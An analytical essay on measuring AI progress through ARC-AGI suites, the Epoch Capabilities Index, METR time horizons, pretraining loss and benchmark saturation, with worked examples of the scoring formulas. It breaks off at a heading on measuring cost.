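Better harnesses explain some of the gains. In late 2025, Poetiq wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, in which the model proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries again. This method suits grid puzzles because a program can test a proposed rule on the example pairs without the answer. ARC Prize (2025) verified that the loop raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Half a year later, Opus 4.8 beat that score without Poetiq's loop, at about a twentieth of the price. On ARC-AGI-3, the Provider Adapter added 37 points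 to Astra's best score, but the record in the standard harness alone rose from 0.5% to 81.2%, so better harnesses cannot be the main cause of the gains there.

Targeted training is the hardest explanation to rule out. ARC Prize believes that training on similar puzzles has helped models on both grid suites, but says it doesn't know by how much. The contests show how much preparation can achieve, with the winning score on the same suite rising from 24% to 91% in one year under contest limits. For ARC-AGI-3, developers had three to five months between the launch and the large score increases, which was enough time to build many similar games and train on them. The semi-private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so such training would have had to teach something broader than the rules of the 25 public games. It is not publicly known whether any developer did this.

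### A text adventure that nobody trained for

A small private test can help here, because no company has a reason to prepare for it. *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* describes a text adventure that the blogger derekjames wrote from scratch and started giving to models in April 2026. The player must find three keys in a 10-room dungeon and use them on the final door.

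The hardest puzzle is a rotating room. The player finds a crank handle in one room and fits it to a mechanism in another. Turning the crank rotates a third room elsewhere in the dungeon, whose openings must line up with those of its neighbours. As it turns, the player hears grinding through the walls and sees a diagram on the wall change. Earlier models treated the diagram as the thing they were controlling. They also often confused directions and treated two facing openings as if both had to be on the north side of their rooms.

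Claude Fable 5 worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but never finished the dungeon. In August, Opus 5 became the first model to finish it, taking 76 turns, where perfect play takes 48. It found the answer partly by accident. It guessed that the crank opened a lock, went to check, found the lock unchanged, and noticed on the way back that a passage had opened to the north. It also wasted seven turns on a magnifying glass and nearly left behind the lantern it needed to use with the glass.

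This success came within weeks of Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3, and both tests reward forming a guess about hidden rules, testing it and dropping it when it fails. That makes it harder to attribute the whole jump to practice on ARC-style games. Pass-or-fail scoring would have hidden Fable 5's progress on the central puzzle, because the model would have scored zero, like the models that failed in April.

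The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on one successful run of one dungeon, with no human baseline. The harness also improved over the same four months, gaining a map, a log of past actions, a chart of causes and effects, and a step that made the model state its hypotheses before each move. derekjames adjusted it again the night before the win. Running Fable 5 in the final harness would show how much of the difference came from the model.

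### What the makers expected

derekjames had thought the crank puzzle would block models "for a good long while". Fable 5 had already solved it before Opus 5 finished the whole dungeon, four months after the first tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, with far more resources and experience, also underestimated how quickly models would improve.

In December 2025, ARC Prize expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas. At the launch in March 2026, it presented the suite as a measure of the gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can explore and learn in unfamiliar situations. Less than six months later, Astra had closed most of that gap, as measured by the suite. If this required new ideas, the companies developed them quickly and did not announce them.

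The foundation did better on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues judged at the start of 2026 that closing the remaining accuracy gap was mainly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap still needed new science. Within the year, four contest teams passed the accuracy threshold with programs that run offline under the contest's compute limits, which suggests that efficiency improved faster than the foundation expected.

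The foundation's clearest mistake before the launch was to expect AI to keep needing substantially more actions than people, even in games it could solve. It built the scoring rule around that difference. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The original expectation still holds for programs that try actions blindly, like the winners of the 2025 preview.

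Astra had no time limit for planning each move, while the human testers had limited time and no scratch pad. A careful player with Astra's advantages should need fewer moves. But earlier models also had no time limit and scored under 1%, so extra thinking time alone didn't produce Astra's result.

The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems. All its suites so far have used tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Few people find either innovation or improving AI systems easy, so a suite that tests them would probably need a human baseline other than untrained members of the public.

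## Combining many suites into one capability scale

A single suite covers only a short stretch of progress. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, the best scores barely changed before and after their steep rise. A chart that runs from GPT-4 in 2023 to the models of 2026 therefore has to combine several suites, which can be linked only through models tested on more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this, which Epoch AI uses in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

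### Capability, difficulty and slope

The method resembles item response theory, which estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items together, on one scale. In the ECI, each AI model is a test taker and each whole suite counts as a single item. The expected score of model m on suite b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the suite's difficulty and α_b is the suite's slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the suite's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88% and three units above 95%. A model one unit below should score 27%, two units below 12% and three units below 5%.

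On a suite with a steep slope, scores go from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability. Such a suite separates similar models well, but only until models improve past that range. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula for two players, with the suite in place of the opponent.

### An example with two suites and three models

Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Easy suite | Hard suite |
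| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | – | 73% |

A and C have no suite in common, so their scores can't be compared directly. If the easy suite has difficulty 0 and both slopes are 1, A's 50% gives it a capability of 0 and B's 88% gives it 2. B scored 12% on the hard suite, which puts it two units below that suite's difficulty, so the difficulty is 4. C's 73% on the hard suite puts it one unit above that, at 5. The scale also predicts the missing scores, 99% for C on the easy suite and 2% for A on the hard one.

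C's position depends entirely on B. If B's developer had trained it on problems like those in the hard suite, and B had scored 27% there instead of 12%, the hard suite's estimated difficulty would be 3 and C's estimated capability would fall by one unit to 4.

The slope of the hard suite is also a guess, because one linking model isn't enough to estimate it. With a slope of 2 instead of 1, the same scores give the hard suite a difficulty of 3 and C a capability of 3.5. A second linking model would make it possible to estimate the slope. A model that scored 95% on the easy suite, for example, would have a capability of 3. It should then score 27% on the hard suite if the slope is 1, but 50% if the slope is 2.

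### From the example to the real index

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 suites, covering about a fifth of the possible model-suite pairs. They left out models with scores on three suites or fewer. They then used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a penalty on extreme values.

The suite scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. As with Elo ratings, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old suite of common-sense questions, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130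 and GPT-5 has 150. A score of 150 is therefore meaningful only in relation to other values on the scale, which has no maximum.

The formula predicts scores fairly well. On suites with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation between models on average. Some of the errors reflect specialisation, which a single number can't represent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the suite of software repairs. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

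The newest suites are the hardest to place on the scale, because when nearly every model scores close to 0%, a suite that is slightly too hard looks much like one that is far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such suites.

### The trend to September 2026

These are some of the models that set a new record on the index when they came out:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
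| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

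Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the non-reasoning models before them. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the non-reasoning models gained 6 a year. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was at about 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. The first reasoning models thus brought a jump of almost 5 points, roughly what the non-reasoning models gained in nine months.

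Epoch AI took the data for these lines on 1 September 2026, one day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. No model had beaten Fable 5 since June, although Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.5 points of it in July. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the three models are effectively tied. One summer without a new record is not enough to show a slowdown.

Scores on the index change much less abruptly than scores on a single suite. Claude Opus 5 scored 20 times as high as Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but only 3.9 points higher on the ECI.

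### Measuring difficulty in human time

The ECI derives a suite's difficulty from the models' scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

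METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In symbols, for a task that takes people time t and a model with horizon h,

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty and a slope β for each model instead of each suite. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

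METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several misreadings of the term "time horizon". The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can check, so the horizon doesn't cover every kind of two-hour job. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than its regular staff would.

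In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026 with 228 tasks, the time horizon of the best models doubles every 196 days when measured since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The previous version, with 170 tasks, gave 165 and 109 days for the two later periods. Between the versions, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs.

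The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for error in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. But if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

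The ECI and METR's time horizon broadly agree. When the ECI came out, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every 130 days. That is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023 but slower than its figure since 2024.

### Where the time horizon runs out

METR's suite has few tasks long enough to test the strongest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of those. The other 26 rely on estimates.

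*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis matter more for long horizons. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

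METR published a new evaluation in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new index called MCI alongside the time horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Raising the scale's ceiling therefore also changed what it measures, because many of the longest and most valuable tasks have no automatic check.

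### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used four measures to test whether progress had sped up. The first two were the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was a mathematics index built for the study from several suites with item response theory, this time treating each question as an item. The fourth came from WeirdML, in which a model writes code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

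WeirdML scores needed an adjustment because guessing can earn points on some problems and a perfect solution may not reach 100%. The adjustment rescaled each result to the range between the guessing score and the best achievable score. If guessing gives 20% and the best achievable score is 90%, a raw score of 55% becomes (55 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 50%.

They then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest is a single straight line. Two others allow a change of pace, one with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models and the other with a single line that may bend at whatever date fits best. The other five can curve upwards, ranging from a slight logarithmic bend, through quadratic, power-law and exponential growth, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

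A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on later ones. Then they added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the test. They decided in advance to give most weight to predictions up to six months ahead. They also repeated the comparison with different selections of models, because a company that releases small updates more often might otherwise appear to progress faster. They left out parts of the data in turn to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

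On three of the measures (the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several fits that curved upward also did well, so the study gives strong evidence of a speed-up but not of its exact shape. The two-line fit also has an advantage because it takes into account which models are reasoning models, while the other fits use only dates.

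WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. The data are also limited, with only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

This exception matters because the other three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in both fields, so both are well suited to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

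### One speed-up or two

A trend in the best score can also hide differences between companies. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, because Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once, at a different time.

Epoch AI's scores fit this account reasonably well. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and by about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5 (June 2026). These rates depend on which models start and end each period, and the second period lasts only eight months.

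The timing matters to a larger dispute over whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress on another index, AECI. METR thought AI assistance probably drove much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't easily judge this for themselves. An alternative explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic got the same boost from reasoning training that OpenAI had got a year earlier. Both explanations predict the same acceleration, so an index can date the change of pace but can't show which explanation is right.

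### What one point means

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The data can't fully support this claim, because the spacing between models depends on the choice of a logistic formula, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a suite as equal to a rise from 88% to 95%.

In the example with three models, A, B and C had capabilities of 0, 2 and 5, so the gap from B to C was 1.5 times the gap from A to B. If we replace every capability and difficulty x with e^x, and change the formula to take logarithms first, the capabilities become 1, 7.4 and 148, and the second gap is 22 times the first. The formula still predicts exactly the same scores, so no test score could show which of the two scales is right.

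Measuring capability in hours doesn't solve the problem, though hours look like a more natural unit. Cotra puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. That upgrade added about seven hours, more than all previous AI progress combined, but about one and a quarter doublings. METR's chart can show a straight line or an explosive curve, depending on whether the vertical axis counts doublings or hours.

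Epoch AI partly concedes the point and says that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. It also compares the index to an IQ test, which has the same problem with units.

Some conclusions hold under any change of units, however. The order of the models stays the same, as does the time each company took to cross a given stretch of the scale. OpenAI took about 8.5 months to go from 150.0 (GPT-5) to 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro), while Anthropic took about 6.5 months to go from 150.0 (Opus 4.5) to 162.5 (Fable 5). Ignoring the margins of error on those scores, Anthropic was faster over that stretch.

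The comparison of 14 points a year with 6 is less reliable, because the two lines mostly cover different stretches of the scale. A sudden jump in September 2024 would be better evidence, since no smooth change of units can turn steady progress into a jump on one date. But the April study's results show that the scores are too noisy to tell a jump from a smooth upward curve. So I trust the finding that progress sped up more than I trust the ratio between the two rates.

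### Which suites go into the index

An index of general capability also depends on which suites people build. Epoch AI looks for suites that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Developers and suite makers currently put much of their effort into programming and mathematics, so a widely used new suite is likely to test one of these. If most of the hard suites in an index test programming, a model that improves only at programming will score higher, and this will look like a gain in general capability.

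Another bias arises because some scores come from developers, who may leave out the bad ones. Epoch AI counters this by running suites itself and by using independent leaderboards that publish every result. It also requires scores from at least four suites for each model.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 155 overall but 160 in mathematics does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160. These indexes show when a model is stronger in some subjects than in others, but they can't make up for subjects that no suite covers. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular suites. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively, so these models' scores may overstate how close they are to the best closed models.

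### A distortion that two scales may share

The speed-up of 2024 seems more convincing because both the ECI and METR's time horizon show it, but the two measures might share a flaw, since each combines different sets of tasks. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new suites for mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, so the ECI switched from older suites to newer ones for measuring the best models around the date of the speed-up. METR's suite similarly joins a set of very short software tasks to a set of longer ones.

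If the items beyond a seam separate models more sharply than the method assumes, the scale overstates progress there. In the three-model example, the gap between B and C was 1.5 units if the hard suite had a slope of 2, but 3 units if the slope was 1. If the true slope were 2 and the fit used 1, progress beyond the seam would look twice as fast as it was. Long tasks may well have steep slopes, because errors compound over many steps.

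Both methods partly protect against this. The ECI estimates a slope for each suite, and METR fits one for each model. But the ECI's penalty on extreme values can make the estimated slope too low for a very steep suite, and METR's single slope per model can't fit short and long tasks equally well if they behave differently.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses item response theory and flexible curves to estimate how the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI changes with the time they take humans, based on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

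During the fast doubling since 2024, METR's time-horizon estimates rose from about 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Most of that tenfold rise fell in the range where difficulty rises little with task length, so the chart probably exaggerates how much models improved in those months. This can't explain the later growth from one hour to several, because difficulty does rise with length in that range.

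WeirdML is a single suite, with no point where different suites are joined, so its flat result also fits the idea of a shared distortion. But it fits Epoch AI's explanation about training and tools equally well. A better test would use a large set of items, from very easy to very hard, that models from before and after September 2024 had all attempted under the same conditions, but few suites cover that range of difficulty.

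### Pretraining loss, a measure without items

Pretraining loss is a measure that uses no questions or tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how wrong its predictions are on text it has never seen, so lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

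Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this as a common measure for AI developers and published OpenAI's record. Perplexity is the same quantity before taking the logarithm. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen code from OpenAI. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

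The break comes more than a year after the one in the ECI. That doesn't refute the earlier speed-up, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Nearly all of the 2024 speed-up could have come from reinforcement learning without appearing in the loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, makes the same point about what the loss leaves out.

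The 2026 break is puzzling in the other direction because the ECI and METR's MCI show no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, published on 5 December, that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer output. Loss doesn't capture this, but most suites reward it. METR presents the idea as a research note with less review than its usual reports.

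The break may also have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep fall is one company catching up, and it would flatten once the backlog was gone. Results from more OpenAI models would settle this, if the company keeps measuring them on the same code. Anthropic's curve can't, because a backlog at OpenAI wouldn't affect it.

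## When a suite stops separating the best models

Combined scales such as the ECI and METR's time horizon need items that are still hard for the newest models. Once the best models solve nearly everything in a suite, their scores no longer show which of them is more capable, and the trend doesn't show further progress. METR faces this problem because it has too few long tasks.

### Saturation, stagnation and human level

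*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The best models' scores must be too close to tell apart statistically, and they must be near the highest score the suite allows. If only the first condition holds, the suite has stagnated. On LiveBench, a suite with regularly updated questions, the top five models all scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. The models may all have lacked the same skills, or the suite may have been too noisy to show how they differed.

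A stagnant suite can become useful again. ARC-AGI-3 was stagnant in April 2026, when the best score was 0.5%, but by September it separated frontier models by tens of points.

Deveci and Ataman use a simpler rule, under which a suite is saturated once any model reaches 80%. By that rule, 27 of their 52 suites were saturated in 2025, and 15 of the other 25 had come out that year. The rule can count a suite as saturated too early. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score had passed 80% by spring 2026 and then rose another 11 points by November.

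A suite can still separate better models after a model passes the average human score. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq's harness with GPT-5.2 scored 75% on ARC-AGI-2, above the average human tester's 60%. Human level also depends on who takes the test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 people, recruited online, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation items of ARC-AGI-1. The two people who tried the private items scored 97% and 98%, so a model at 80% would be above one human baseline and well below the other.

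### Why the real ceiling can be below 100%

A perfect score is out of reach if some items are faulty. The stored answer may be wrong, the question may omit essential information, or an automatic check may reject a correct solution. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI found checks that rejected correct solutions in SWE-bench Verified. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a version of AgentBench OS, a set of computer tasks, that leaves out six ill-posed tasks from the original 125. If no correct solution could pass those six, the highest achievable score on the original version was 95.2%.

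A hidden ceiling makes late progress look smaller than it is. Suppose 5% of a suite's items are impossible and a model improves from 90% to 93%. Its failures seem to drop by 30%, from 10% of the suite to 7%. But if the impossible items are excluded, its failures drop by 60%, from 5% of the suite to 2%. A score well above the real ceiling is a warning sign that the model may have seen the faulty answers.

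Suite makers can reduce this risk by testing the tasks on people. ARC Prize reports that every semi-private task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two people within two attempts.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top five models cluster. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth-best and n the number of items. The calculation is

n_eff = √n

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff)

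R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, measured in standard errors. If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap widens, the index falls toward 0. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high, while an index from 0.01 up to 0.3 counts as low.

The standard error follows the usual formula for a difference between two scores, but with the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because suites range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the very large ones would otherwise dominate the comparison.

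That choice has a large effect. Take a suite of 400 items on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%:

| Size used in the formula | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors (R) | Index | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (√400) | 7.8 points | 0.39 | 0.86 | High |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 1.72 | 0.05 | Low |

The same scores on the same suite can thus count as high or low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index for their 60 suites using the full number of items, the suites stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 kept their label. The index is therefore better for ranking suites than for counting how many are saturated.

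Neither version agrees well with an ordinary significance test. In the example, the full-size version gives the suite a "low" label even though the gap between the first and fifth models is 1.72 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the suite can't reliably separate them. The gap between the best and worst of five equally good models with independent errors would typically be about 1.6 standard errors by chance. The reduced version has the opposite problem on large suites. With 10,000 items, scores of 95% and 92% are almost nine standard errors apart, but the index is still 0.48, which counts as moderate saturation.

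The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the top model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 with a top score of about 79%. ARC-AGI-3 would have had an index of at least 0.96 in April 2026, even if the fifth-best model had scored zero. A high index shows only that the top models' scores are close together, so readers have to check the scores themselves to see whether they are near the maximum.

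### What 60 suites have in common

To find out which suites saturate, Akhtar and colleagues searched 61 reports from major AI developers, along with widely cited papers. They kept only text-based suites with usable leaderboards, then added others to cover missing kinds. The final 60 were between one month and nearly ten years old. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each suite, such as its age, its size and how its makers wrote the items.

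Of the 60 suites, 29 (nearly half) had high or very high saturation, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. That share is rough because the counts include stagnated suites and depend on the reduced size in the formula.

Age and number of items were the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. About 43% of suites from the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference alone is too small to rule out chance. Larger suites were less saturated, but this is partly an effect of the formula. With scores of 95% and 92%, going from 400 items to 10,000 lowers the index from 0.86 to 0.48, even though the gap between the scores is the same.

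Several common precautions against saturation made no measurable difference. Suites that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice suites. Multilingual suites seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Suites written by experts did seem to last longer than others of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private suites and reject the idea that public ones saturate faster. But only four of the 60 suites were private, so it is easy to read too much into this finding. Even if private test data halved the risk of saturation, from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four private suites would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the data would seem to show no benefit. Besides, keeping items private is meant to stop answers from leaking, and a suite can saturate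 without leaks as models learn to solve the items.

### ARC-AGI is no longer an exception

Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as an expert-written suite that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* called the first two suites effectively saturated. The claim was premature for ARC-AGI-2, but by November the scores on ARC Prize's list supported it. The table applies both versions of the index to those scores and to the standard-harness scores from ARC Prize and Faisal.

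| Suite | Best score | Fifth-best score | Items | Index with √n | Index with n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | 93.8% | 120 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| ARC-AGI-3, best listed results | 100% | 97.5% | 55 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 81.2% | 30.2% | 55 | 0.005 | Near 0 |

On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are tied at exactly 98.5%. ARC Prize documents that the semi-private set has only 100 tasks, so each entry is missing the equivalent of one and a half tasks. Such an exact tie suggests that the models all fail the same tasks, which could be faulty or just very hard. Human results don't show which, because the two testers who together solved every task worked on the private set rather than the semi-private one. Results for each task would show whether the models fail the same tasks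 and give the same answers to them.

The top five models on ARC-AGI-2 all score near the maximum and can't be told apart statistically, so the suite meets both conditions for saturation. The first and fifth are 2 points apart, less than the ordinary standard error of 2.9 points. However, the index is only moderate, at 0.61, when the formula uses all 120 items. On ARC-AGI-3, the best listed results are bunched near 100%, but scores with the standard harness still vary widely between models. Saturation therefore depends on the test procedure as well as the suite, and a tester can sometimes delay it by keeping the harness minimal.

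Whether a suite still separates models also depends on which models people compare. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 84.5% in November. The 2019 suite still separates small or cheap models well.

### Adding harder items

Adding more items of the same difficulty to a saturated suite helps little. Separating a model at 95% accuracy from one at 94% takes about 4,000 items at the usual 95% confidence level, if errors are independent. A few hundred items that only some frontier models can solve would be more useful.

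Suite makers can also modify existing items. In Connections, a daily puzzle from *The New York Times*, the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. As the best models approached the top score on his test based on these puzzles, the developer Lech Mazur made a harder version called Extended Connections, which adds up to four words that belong to no group. Adding four such words raises the number of possible answers from about 2.6 million to about 12.7 billion. The extra words also remove a shortcut in the original puzzle, where a player who has found three groups knows the fourth because only four words remain.

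Extended Connections tests the same knowledge of words and associations as the original, which makes it a natural successor. But every puzzle is harder, so its scores can't directly continue the old line on a chart. The tester has to rerun some older models on the new version, ideally ones that scored less than perfectly on the old one.

Adding new items to the old ones creates a similar break. If a model scores 98% on 100 old items and 10% on 100 new ones, its combined score is 54%. A chart that switched from the old score to the combined one would show a 44-point drop in the month when the items changed. Publishing separate scores for the old and new items avoids this and lets the original series continue for as long as it is informative.

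### Replacing the suite

A maker can also start again with a different kind of task, as ARC Prize did when it moved from grid puzzles to games. A new suite can test abilities that the old one left out, but the trend starts again near zero and tracks something different. A fall from 85% on ARC-AGI-2 to under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not mean that any model got worse.

Linking the two suites on one scale, as the ECI does, requires models with informative scores on both, and these are scarce when the new suite is much harder. In July 2026, xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 52.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.32% on ARC-AGI-3. Its ARC-AGI-2 score helps to place other models on that suite, but its near-zero ARC-AGI-3 score provides little information. By November, the leading models in the standard harness were instead close together on ARC-AGI-2 and far apart on ARC-AGI-3. The best time to link two suites is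 the short period between these stages, so a maker should release the new suite before the old one is saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that makers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a suite. When a suite is used to track a long trend, retiring it should mean that testers stop using it to rank the best models. They can still run it occasionally to check that new models have not lost an old skill, and to compare smaller models with earlier frontier models.

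### Measuring cost instead

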